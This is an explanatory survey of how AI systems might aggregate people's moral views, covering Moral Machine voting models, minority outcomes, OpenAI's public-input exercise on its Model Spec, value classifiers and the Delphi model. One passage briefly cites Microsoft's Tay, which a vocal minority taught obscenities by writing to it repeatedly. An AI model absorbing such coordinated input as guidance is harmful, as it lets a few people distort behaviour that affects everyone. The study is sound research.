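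In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik use the term "social aggregation" for combining different people's views. They distinguish it from "moral aggregation", which includes combining several values into one assessment. They write that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on social aggregation, often only implicitly.

### Who answers and who can't

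The hospital could ask the robot's users, everyone the robot affects, the general public, or experts.

Asking only users is easy, but it leaves out other people harmed by the users' choices. In Baum's example, a self-driving car that learns from its passengers may drive faster, which saves them time but pollutes everyone else's air. One study he cites found that energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how the car's software drove.

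A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, asked the people involved in its work which organisations should receive donated food. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the voters as a few dozen representatives of donors and recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 pairwise comparisons, and models fitted to their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the problem well and took it seriously, but the people who eat the food had a say only through the organisations that distribute it.

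Awad and colleagues trace the preference for experts to Plato and the case for involving the public to the American philosopher John Dewey. They also suggest why expert committees write vague rules. When every side of a trade-off is defensible, choosing one is a heavy responsibility for a few people, and some of them will have to defend a result they disagree with. A public survey spreads that responsibility across many more people, perhaps so many that none of them feels responsible.

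Baum asks whether people with cruel values should have standing. Leaving them out seems sensible but requires someone to define who they are, and ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time.

Children, future people and animals can't answer for themselves. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but parents care enough about their children to represent them reasonably well. Future people don't have such representatives, because living people tend to discount what happens later. A robot that learned how to treat livestock only from farm managers might treat animals worse than human farmhands do.

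The usual remedy is a proxy, someone who states what the absent party would want. A daughter could answer for a mother with advanced dementia, but she may have her own stake in the answers, for example if she is the person the robot wakes at night. Proxies could also answer for future people, but future people could vastly outnumber the living. If each person counted equally, the proxies' answers would then outweigh those of everyone alive.

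### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that combines the views of 1,303,778 Moral Machine players. It has four steps.

1. Collect pairwise comparisons. They had 18,254,285, or about 14 from each player.
2. Use each player's answers to estimate that player's weights for 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. Average the weights over all the players.
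4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the averaged weights to predict how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The car would use this system only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do. The system averages the models beforehand because the car couldn't run all 1.3 million of them in the split second it has to act.

Each voter's model resembles the logistic one. An option's score is its weighted total plus random variation, which here follows a bell curve. Because of this variation, the averaged model gives each possible ranking of the options a probability, rather than predicting a single ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of an electorate, so a ranking with a probability of 20% counts as the view of 20% of voters.

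Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so the designer normally has to defend a choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this with a property called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. In this invented example, 100 nurses rank the robot's three options.

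| Accept above call | Nurses | The same ranking with the two exchanged | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, remind, call | 30 | Call, remind, accept | 20 |
| Accept, call, remind | 15 | Call, accept, remind | 10 |
| Remind, accept, call | 15 | Remind, call, accept | 10 |

Accepting swap-dominates calling because the left-hand number is at least as large in every row. If the last row were 10 and 15, a majority of 55 to 45 would still prefer accepting, but accepting would no longer swap-dominate calling.

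Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if one option swap-dominates all the others, any reasonable voting rule will place it first or tied for first. A rule is "reasonable" if it treats all voters and all options alike, and if moving an option up in someone's ranking never worsens that option's result. Most familiar rules qualify, including counting first choices. In their model, the option with the highest weighted total always swap-dominates the rest, so the car only has to add up the averaged weights for each option and choose the highest total, without running an election.

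The proof applies to the averaged model, though, not to the real voters. Averaging two opposed camps produces an electorate of moderates who differ only by chance, and different voting rules easily produce the same result for such an electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with several models instead of one. This could be more accurate, but their proof would no longer apply.

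To test the averaging, they compared the system's choices on 3,000 dilemmas with those of a fuller simulated vote. For that vote, they repeatedly drew a player at random and used that player's own model to rank the options. The two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

These figures show that averaging the models loses little, but they don't show that the models predict the players' votes accurately. Nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have voted on those dilemmas. In a separate test with 20 simulated voters whose true weights were known, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3% of the time with 10 features and 74.6% with 20. The real players each gave about half as many answers, on dilemmas with more than 20 features. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many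 people. That seems likely for careless clicks, but averaging won't remove a mistake that most players share.

### How much a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed how averaging people's weights affects a minority in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They assumed two groups, with everyone in a group having the same weights, and counted how often each group gets the outcome it prefers when the two disagree.

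An example with two features shows the effect (own illustration, using Feffer and colleagues' formula). Suppose 70% of people care only about the patient's autonomy and 30% only about preventing harm. Written as (autonomy, harm prevention), the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). Drawn as arrows, they are 90 degrees apart. The average across everyone is (0.7, 0.3), an arrow 23.2 degrees from the majority's.

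Suppose that calling the doctor reduces autonomy by 1 point and prevents 2 points of harm. The total for calling is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so the robot accepts the refusal, as the majority wants. If calling prevents 3 points of harm, the total is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2 and the robot calls. The robot does what the minority wants only when the harm prevented is more than 7/3 times the autonomy lost.

Each case is also an arrow, which shows how much better or worse calling is on each feature. If these arrows point in all directions equally often, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

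share = angle between the average and the majority / angle between the two groups

This is 23.2/90, or about 26%, which is less than the minority's 30% of the population. The table gives the share for other angles.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
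| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The more the groups disagree, the smaller the minority's share becomes. At 150 degrees, the minority would have to count the patient's getting her own way against an option. Its weights are then about (−0.87, 0.5), and the average is (0.44, 0.15). Most of the minority's influence cancels part of the majority's weight on autonomy, which shortens the average arrow but hardly turns it. Only the arrow's direction affects the robot's choices.

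Feffer and colleagues compare these shares with the minority's share of the population, which is a demanding standard. If the hospital held a separate vote on every case, the 70% majority would win every dispute. So averaging can serve a minority better than ordinary majority voting, although it serves the minority worst when the groups are furthest apart.

The exact percentages depend on Feffer and colleagues' assumptions that cases point evenly in all directions and that every arrow has the same length. A robot that mostly meets refusals of life-saving drugs would not see such an even spread of cases, and would side with the harm-averse minority more often than 26% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues don't rescale the weights before averaging them, so a player who answered very consistently can have larger weights and pull the average further than an equally sincere player who hesitated.

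### Answering strategically

Feffer and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone answers honestly. They let each group report whatever weights would bring the average closest to its true view, and prove that the majority can cancel anything the minority reports.

In the 90-degree example, the majority would report weights of about (0.90, −0.43), pretending to think that preventing harm is bad. The average becomes 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 for autonomy and 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 = 0 for preventing harm. The robot then ignores harm, and the minority's share of disputed cases drops from 26% to zero. The minority can't recover by exaggerating, because its honest answer is its best reply.

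The same happens to a 30% minority at any angle below about 155 degrees, including 150. Above that angle, one group can always gain by changing its answers, so no pair of reports is stable. For a 45% minority, the limit is about 125 degrees (own calculation). The majority wins every dispute wherever a stable outcome exists.

Feffer and colleagues argue that people can skew the result by misreporting their views without conspiring, as long as each person knows the size of the groups and which side the average favours. Few patients filling in a survey would know that. They would also be judging pairs of cases instead of reporting weights, which makes it harder to lie effectively. An organised campaign is more plausible. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its interactions with Twitter users. A vocal minority taught it obscenities by writing to it repeatedly. Giving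 each person one vote would have limited the damage but would not have stopped people from misreporting their views.

### Medians, lotteries and common ground

A designer could replace the average weight for each feature with the median, the middle value when everyone's weights are sorted. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, this removes the incentive to lie about one's weights. But the person in the middle always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

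Random dictatorship draws one person by lot and uses that person's weights. A 30% minority then gets its way in 30% of disputes on average. Nobody gains by lying, because people's answers matter only if they are drawn, and then they want those answers to be true. But economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone except the winner. If a hospital drew one name for good, one person's eccentric views could guide the robot for years. If it drew a new name for every refusal, two patients in the same condition could get different treatment purely by luck.

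Another approach is to look for statements that opposed groups both accept. In a hypothetical survey, the hospital asks the same two groups, the 70% and the 30%, about two rules.

| Rule | Majority approval | Minority approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report a lucid patient's refusal | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Tell the patient before calling the doctor | 70% | 66% | 68.8% |

The first rule narrowly wins on overall approval, but nearly everyone in the minority rejects it. If the hospital ranks each rule by its approval in whichever group likes it less, the second rule wins easily. A robot following that rule would offend few people, but the rule doesn't settle when to call the doctor, which is what the groups disagree about. Feffer and colleagues suggest that voting needs discussion alongside it, so that people with opposing values can try to work out a solution they can accept.

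### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported an attempt to use shared views to revise the rules for a widely used language model. These rules are in the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where the ideal answer is open to dispute, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, all without reading the Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about how to answer.

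A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied it. That training could have made the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

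OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response once the number of participants grows.

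OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy, practical limits, and risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. It adopted some changes for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected others because they conflicted with its principles or weren't feasible. It was less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's order of priority. The public therefore influenced a document that guides the models, and OpenAI decided how much. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

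In Baum's terms, the participants had standing as advisers but not as voters. That is a reasonable starting point, because the 1,000 participants judged single responses and did not have to weigh one principle against another. But it does not make the Spec the public's choice, and OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations. In a later account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback mechanisms like this one.

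### One setting or many

OpenAI focused on preferences the participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for future research. It mentions the possibility of having several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. It also lets users personalise its models, because no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone.

Giving each user separate settings is still a choice about whose answers count, because it counts only that user's. It works best when a decision affects mainly the person who makes it. A patient who refuses a painkiller could reasonably choose whether the robot tells the doctor, and the hospital wouldn't need to average her view with anyone else's. If she has tuberculosis and refuses her antibiotics, her choice also puts other patients at risk, and they should have a say.

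They also need a default for people who never choose or can't. Baum makes this point about cars, whose passengers will sometimes neglect to pick a driving mode. The patients who leave the care robot's setting alone may well include the most confused, who are least able to change it, so the hospital's default would matter most for them.

Separate settings for each region or ward are a compromise, and the differences between countries in the Moral Machine results give some reason to consider them. But the result depends on where the boundaries lie, as it does with electoral districts. Suppose a hospital has ten wards with ten nurses each, every ward decides by majority vote, and 30 of the 100 nurses want the robot to call the doctor more often. If three of them work on each ward, they lose every vote, but if six of them work on each of five wards, they win on half the wards (own example).

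## Detecting values in what people write

A survey or a vote covers only the people who take part. But many others have already written about refused medicine, in complaints, letters to the ward and posts on carers' forums. Researchers can use a text classifier to look for values in these texts without asking the writers anything.

### How to build a value classifier

Building a classifier usually takes four steps.

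1. Choose a list of values. Many researchers use the five moral foundations, which also underlie one of Seakgwa's questionnaires: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Others use a list of 19 values based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It makes finer distinctions, for instance between personal security and the security of society.
2. Have annotators, who are people paid or recruited to label texts, mark the values in each text.
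3. Train a program on most of the labelled texts until its labels resemble the annotators'.
4. Test it on the remaining texts, and then on texts about a different subject. A hospital would care most about the test on a different subject, because the main public datasets are largely about politics and news.

Word lists are an older method that needs no training. The Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009 lists words typical of each foundation, and software counts how often they occur in a text. Its several successors include a second edition and a crowdsourced extension. Word lists need few resources and are easy to inspect, but *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) describes their accuracy as very low. For example, a list that includes "care" would count the word in "I couldn't care less", even though the phrase expresses indifference.

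Another option is to skip the training and give a large language model instructions instead. For *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), researchers told three such models to act as experts in moral psychology and mark each foundation as true or false for a given text.

### One post, three labels

Suppose a daughter writes on a carers' forum, "The nurse let Mum refuse her tablets again. What are we paying them for?" Three annotators could each label this post differently.

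| Annotator's reading | Label |
|---|---|
| The mother's health is at risk | Care |
| The family isn't getting what it pays for | Fairness |
| The nurse should have insisted | Authority |

All three readings are reasonable, so the dataset needs a rule for combining them. Skórski and Landowska count a value as present if any annotator marked it, which gives the post three labels. A majority rule would give it none. A classifier that predicts only "care" finds one of the three labels under the first rule and produces a false positive under the second. This makes it hard to compare scores from studies that use different rules.

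None of the five foundations covers the mother's right to refuse. Liberty, the sixth value, would come closest. Seakgwa's scenarios lacked it, and Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, also left it out of their classifier because the available datasets label it inconsistently.

Annotators can still agree fairly well. Fu and Rizoiu had three people label 100 tweets about Covid-19, and their labels agreed 83% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.76, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

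### Datasets and scores

The table lists some of the main datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 34,987 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy | Five foundations, each positive or negative |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 17,886 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday moral life | Moral foundations |
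| Values behind arguments (2022) | About 5,000 items | Schwartz's values |
| ValueEval 2024 | 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and manifestos | 19 Schwartz values |

The last two datasets are for the harder task of finding the values behind an argument, even when the writer doesn't name them. *EAVIT* (2025) credits Kiesel and colleagues with setting up this task in 2022. In the newer dataset, about half of the sentences express no value, and according to *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) the rest express about 1.1 values on average.

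Researchers usually score classifiers with a number called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the classifier's labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of the annotators' labels that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is often low for rare values. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 forum posts appeal to sanctity, and a classifier flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950. Its recall is 80%, but only 40 of the 135 posts it flags appeal to sanctity, so its precision is 30% and its F1 is 0.43 (own example).

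Fu and Rizoiu compared their classifier, CHARM, with earlier systems on nine datasets. CHARM and Mformer were trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news, while MoVa and Qwen rely on instructions to a language model. The table gives F1 for six of the datasets.

| Texts | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Reddit comments | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
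| News | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Debate arguments (new) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Everyday rules of thumb (new) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Psychologists' vignettes (new) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Mformer averages 0.65 on the three kinds of text it learned from, but only 0.44 on the five datasets that were new to it (own calculation). The new texts don't seem to be harder, because MoVa, which wasn't trained on any of them, scores slightly higher on the new datasets (0.51) than on the other three (0.47). So Mformer probably learned a lot about how people argue on Twitter that doesn't help elsewhere. CHARM also averages 0.51 on the new datasets, so training gave no clear advantage over good instructions on unfamiliar subjects.

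Skórski and Landowska found a similar drop. Their classifier averaged 0.74 on tweets when trained on tweets, and 0.60 when trained on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model released in 2025, averaged 0.53 with simple instructions (own averages). It missed about two thirds of the tweets that annotators had marked for loyalty or sanctity. Some of these misses may come from the labelling rule, which counts a tweet as expressing loyalty even if only one annotator marked it that way. Newer language models may do better.

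Scores for Schwartz's 19 values are much lower. The best score in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) was 0.31, averaged over all the values so that rare ones count as much as common ones. For humility and two other values, no system reached 0.18. The best of three large language models scored 0.24 without labelled examples, though the largest dated from 2024 and Yeste and Rosso regard the three models' scores as a minimum.

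### What improves accuracy

Some sentences are ambiguous on their own. In one of Yeste and Rosso's test articles, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to keep up its living standards. Their classifier predicted caring for others when given only this sentence, but predicted societal security, as the annotators had, when also given the whole article and two notes about societal security. Adding the full article raised the average F1 of the trained classifiers by 0.025 to 0.038, but all three large language models scored lower with it than with the sentence alone.

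Yeste and Rosso also gave the classifiers short definitions of values and notes on how to tell similar ones apart. This raised F1 by 0.013 to 0.030. The large language models improved only when the notes were relevant to the sentence. A trained classifier gained almost as much from randomly chosen notes as from relevant ones, probably because it was trained repeatedly on the same 58 notes and learned what the labels meant.

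CHARM uses a second theory of morality, which traces moral rules to seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours. When Fu and Rizoiu removed this theory from the model, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the vignettes. They also trained CHARM on passages that annotators had highlighted as their reasons for a label, which helped most with longer texts.

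The simplest solution for a hospital is to label some of its own texts. A few hundred posts about medicine could well be more useful than thousands of tweets about elections.

### The Moral Choice Machine

A classifier finds values in individual texts. In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues tried to extract moral attitudes from a whole body of text.

Their method uses a text embedding, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers (512 of them here) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, drawn as arrows. To find out whether lying is acceptable, the software compares the question with two opposite answers:

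score = cos("Should I lie?", "Yes, you should") − cos("Should I lie?", "No, you should not")

If the similarities were 0.62 and 0.66 (invented figures), the score would be −0.04, which indicates a leaning against lying. The software repeats this with ten phrasings of the question, such as "Is it okay to lie?" and "Is it polite to lie?", and averages the scores.

Many of the scores look sensible, but others are very odd.

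| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | +0.036 |
| Kill time | +0.009 |
| Torture prisoners | +0.003 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

Schramowski and colleagues' method distinguishes killing time from killing people, which a word list could not do. But it also rates eating animal products as worse than killing people, and it rates torturing prisoners as roughly neutral. They acknowledge that comparisons between very different actions are questionable.

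The scores may mostly reflect how pleasant the words are. "Picnic" and "brunch" are among the ten highest-scoring verbs. "Harm people" scores −0.058, but the score rises to +0.019 if the people are "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny", although that makes harming them worse, if anything. Across 100 verbs, the scores correlated at 0.73 with a simpler measure of how closely each verb is associated with pleasant or unpleasant words. Schramowski and colleagues present this as support for the method, but the two measures would also correlate if both pick up pleasantness. They had also chosen the 50 most pleasant and 50 most unpleasant verbs, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation.

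It's hard to say whose values such a number represents. The embedding came from web forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia, and the original training data isn't public. People who wrote more had more influence on it, and none of them was answering the question. The same technique reproduces gender stereotypes, linking "nurse" with women and "president" with men, and it can't separate a society's moral rules from its prejudices.

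Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the embedding on particular collections of text to compare periods and cultures. Among 127 actions, becoming a good parent ranked third in news from 1987 and first in news from 1996–97. In news from 2008–09 it ranked ninth, and going to work and going to school were near the top. They interpret this as a change in moral attitudes. But going to church ranks 110th in books from 1510 to 1699 and 19th in the news of 1996–97, and it is hard to believe that people valued churchgoing less in the earlier period. Travelling to Germany ranks second in a collection of religious books and national constitutions, although "travel" and "Germany" never occur together there, probably because the embedding was first trained on modern text.

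### Choices and written reasons together

Because different values can lead to the same choice, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, by Enrico Liscio and colleagues, combines people's choices with their written reasons.

The data came from a 2020 online consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 reasons. Four annotators drew up a list of 18 values from these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent.

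They first treated a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons given for that policy mentioned it. A participant's score for a value is the total points she gave to the policies it is relevant to. If her written reason for a policy mentions one value but not others that she seemed to rank higher, the software subtracts the points she gave that policy from the scores of those other values, on the assumption that they didn't matter to her for that policy.

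In the paper's example, a participant gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. If we extend this example, she might give a written reason only for the third policy, which leaves energy to the market, and mention only leadership in it.

| Value | Score from choices | Score after reading her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
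| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cooperation falls from second place to fourth. The correction is especially important for cost-effectiveness, which was relevant to all six policies and would otherwise score 100 for every participant, whatever they chose.

Liscio and colleagues tested the method by having two evaluators read participants' choices and written reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. The full method, which also breaks ties and compares the reasons given for different policies, matched the judgments the evaluators agreed on 2.64 times as often as estimates based on choices alone. Estimates based on written reasons alone did nearly as well as the full method.

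The two evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged, which weakens this result. Nobody asked the participants what their priorities were. The evaluators were outsiders who read the same written reasons that the method used, which may have favoured methods that rely on those reasons.

Liscio and colleagues also designed a way to check with participants whose choices and reasons disagree. The software ranks each participant's values twice, once from their choices and once from their reasons. It then selects the participants whose rankings differ most and prompts them to check whether it has classified their reasons correctly. If it hasn't, they correct it, and the classifier learns from the correction. If it has, they could reconsider their choices or explain them further.

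In the experiment, though, the software used the annotators' existing labels in place of answers from participants. The classifier came close to its best possible F1 of 0.64 once it had labels for about 30% of the reasons, which supports the idea of labelling a sample of one's own texts. But choosing the people whose rankings differed most worked no better than choosing people at random. The strategy tended to pick people who had written very little, which gave the classifier little to learn from. It picked them because a ranking based on one or two reasons consists mostly of ties and so differs a lot from a ranking based on choices.

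### Mentioning a value and holding it

The daughter's post about the tablets describes her mother exercising self-direction, one of Schwartz's values, but the daughter is complaining about it. A classifier that only detects whether a value is present could record self-direction and lead the hospital to think the daughter supports her mother's right to refuse. A similar problem arises when a news article reports a minister's values, which the journalist may not share.

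More detailed labels can help. According to *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), annotators for the ValueEval data recorded whether each value was attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels, as many studies do. Fu and Rizoiu kept a similar distinction, such as between care and harm, but it made the task harder. On the same set of tweets, CHARM's F1 was 0.59 for the five foundations and 0.47 when it separated the positive and negative sides of each. Even these labels don't show what the writer wants. A daughter who writes "Mum got her way" could be pleased or furious, but in both cases the sentence describes self-direction as attained.

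Researchers could also look for values in what people repost, which would cover people who rarely write anything themselves. Fu and Rizoiu tried to predict who repeatedly retweeted whom in discussions of Covid-19. Adding moral profiles to information about users' behaviour and contacts improved the predictions only slightly. The original poster's moral language was a better predictor than the retweeter's, so retweets seem to be better evidence of which posts spread than of the retweeters' values.

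Every method based on text has trouble representing people who write little. In the Dutch consultation, 500 of the 1,376 participants (36%) gave no written reasons, so the software could only use their choices. On a forum, someone who posts every day can outweigh dozens of people who post once. The hospital could count writers instead of posts, but it would still miss patients who are too ill to write. Yeste and Rosso advise against using value classifiers to profile individuals, which seems right given an F1 of 0.31. A hospital could more safely use one to find common concerns, and then ask people about them.

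### What researchers mean by "moral"

Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, reviewed 92 papers on morality in language processing and found that 61 (66%) didn't define the terms they used. Some treated "moral" and "ethical" as the same thing, and others used "morality" to mean values or moral foundations. Vida and colleagues count *The Moral Choice Machine* among the papers that mix up "moral" and "ethics".

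Researchers could describe a program as measuring morality if it detects whether a post discusses right and wrong, identifies the values the post appeals to, or classifies the behaviour it describes as acceptable or unacceptable. A hospital that wanted to know what carers value could use only a program that identifies values.

The papers also relied on a narrow range of material. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary was used in 35 of them and Twitter data in 32. Only 33 papers named the language they worked with, which was English in about three quarters of those cases. Moral foundations theory was the basis for 49 papers, while 17 mentioned neither moral psychology nor moral philosophy.

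Vida and colleagues recommend that researchers build on ethical theories, name the theory they use, define their terms, and use those terms consistently. Building on ethical theories matters most for programs that issue moral verdicts. A program that only detects values doesn't need a theory of what is right, but it does need a clear account of what counts as a value. Some later work defines its terms more carefully. Yeste and Rosso, for example, define their main terms in their introduction and distinguish the values a text expresses from any values a language model might itself have.

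## Training a language model on moral judgements

A value classifier can detect that a carer's post appeals to authority, but not whether the nurse did anything wrong. To get verdicts, researchers have trained language models on people's judgements of everyday situations. The best-known of these models is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and got a short verdict, for example that ignoring a phone call was rude but ignoring an unknown phone call was okay.

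Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the model in the preprint *Delphi* (2021). Their journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), has new tests and more modest claims.

### Where the judgements came from

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, out of existing datasets. The journal version gives these sizes.

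| Source | Items | What the annotators did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Wrote rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Wrote short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Marked whether social media posts were offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Labelled short, clear-cut scenarios as right or wrong |

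Not all of the labels come from people judging the action itself. For Moral Stories, annotators were asked to write one moral and one immoral action, and each action was labelled accordingly. For Social Bias Frames, people judged posts, and Jiang and colleagues turned each post into an action, such as saying that we should not lower our standards to hire women.

The total of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgements people made, because software produced several training items from one judgement. It wrote an opposite of the rule about protecting feelings ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"), and Delphi was trained to agree with the rule and disagree with its opposite. The software also attached actions to their background situations, turned statements into questions, and varied the punctuation and capitals so that Delphi could cope with untidy typing. This gave about 478,000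 statements to accept or reject and 1.2 million situations to judge.

The journal version describes the annotators as mainly educated, white Americans. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) points out that all the sources drew at least partly on Reddit. Three of the five datasets in the preprint relied heavily on a single Reddit forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

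### Training and forms of answer

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Further training on common-sense questions turned T5 into a model called Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues chose Unicorn because moral judgements often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether it's all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electric shocks. They then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for four passes through the data, which took about 72 hours.

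Delphi responds to a situation with a class (good, bad or discretionary, meaning it's up to the person) and a few words of text, such as "it's irresponsible". When the input is a statement, Delphi agrees or disagrees with it. In the preprint, Delphi could also compare two situations and pick the more acceptable one.

The class and the text of an answer can contradict each other. In one of the preprint's examples, the answer for wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party has the class "bad" and the text "It's expected".

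Delphi adjusted its judgements to the details of a case better than earlier models did. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added context to test this. Whenever the context changed people's judgements, Delphi's changed in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

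### What 92.8% accuracy means

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 situations and statements it had not been trained on. Three crowdworkers rated each written answer as plausible or not. In 92.8% of cases, at least two of the three rated the answer plausible. But a plausible answer isn't necessarily the one a person would have given. Someone who thinks that skipping a party is fine might still rate "it's rude" as plausible.

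The automatic scoring is also lenient because it merges "good" and "discretionary" into a single class, so a model that praises an act people merely tolerate is scored as correct. For a care robot, there is a large difference between "you should call the doctor" and "you may call the doctor".

| | 2021 preprint | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Source datasets | Five | Mainly four, without Scruples |
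| Forms of answer | Situations, statements, comparisons | Situations, statements |
| Delphi | 92.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, best result | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, no examples | – | 79.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4, two general language models from OpenAI, that such models need explicit moral teaching, and the preprint calls the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines. The scores support a weaker conclusion. In the journal version, GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from at most 30 worked examples in its instructions, and it scored higher with them than GPT-4 did without examples. Thirty examples can't teach a model much about morality, so they probably helped mainly by showing GPT-3 what kind of answer the testers wanted.

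Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 items. Training on the rest added about 6 percentage points. A hospital with a couple of thousand judgements about refused medicine could therefore get much of the accuracy of a larger dataset by training an existing model, provided that new cases resembled the ones it had collected.

### ETHICS and Scruples

Two of the preprint's sources, ETHICS (Hendrycks et al., 2021) and Scruples (Lourie et al., 2021), treat disagreement in opposite ways.

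| | ETHICS | Scruples |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Largely crowdworkers | Reddit users for the anecdotes, crowdworkers for the dilemmas |
| What they judged | Clear-cut scenarios | 32,000 real-life anecdotes, and dilemmas that pair two actions |
| The question | Is this right or wrong, according to one of five moral views? | Who was in the wrong? Which action is less ethical? |
| Disagreement | Mostly avoided by choosing clear cases | Kept, so that a model can learn to predict a spread of judgements |

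ETHICS is useful for checking whether a model can follow a particular moral theory, because it covers five views, namely justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 training examples for each view, and it did better than T5 and Unicorn with the same training. So a model that has learned everyday moral judgements can be a reasonable starting point for one based on a moral theory.

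ETHICS is less useful for learning what people think about hard cases, because its makers left those cases out. A case about refusing medicine is more like the anecdotes in Scruples, where both sides have a point. The journal version of Delphi uses short scenarios from ETHICS but leaves out Scruples.

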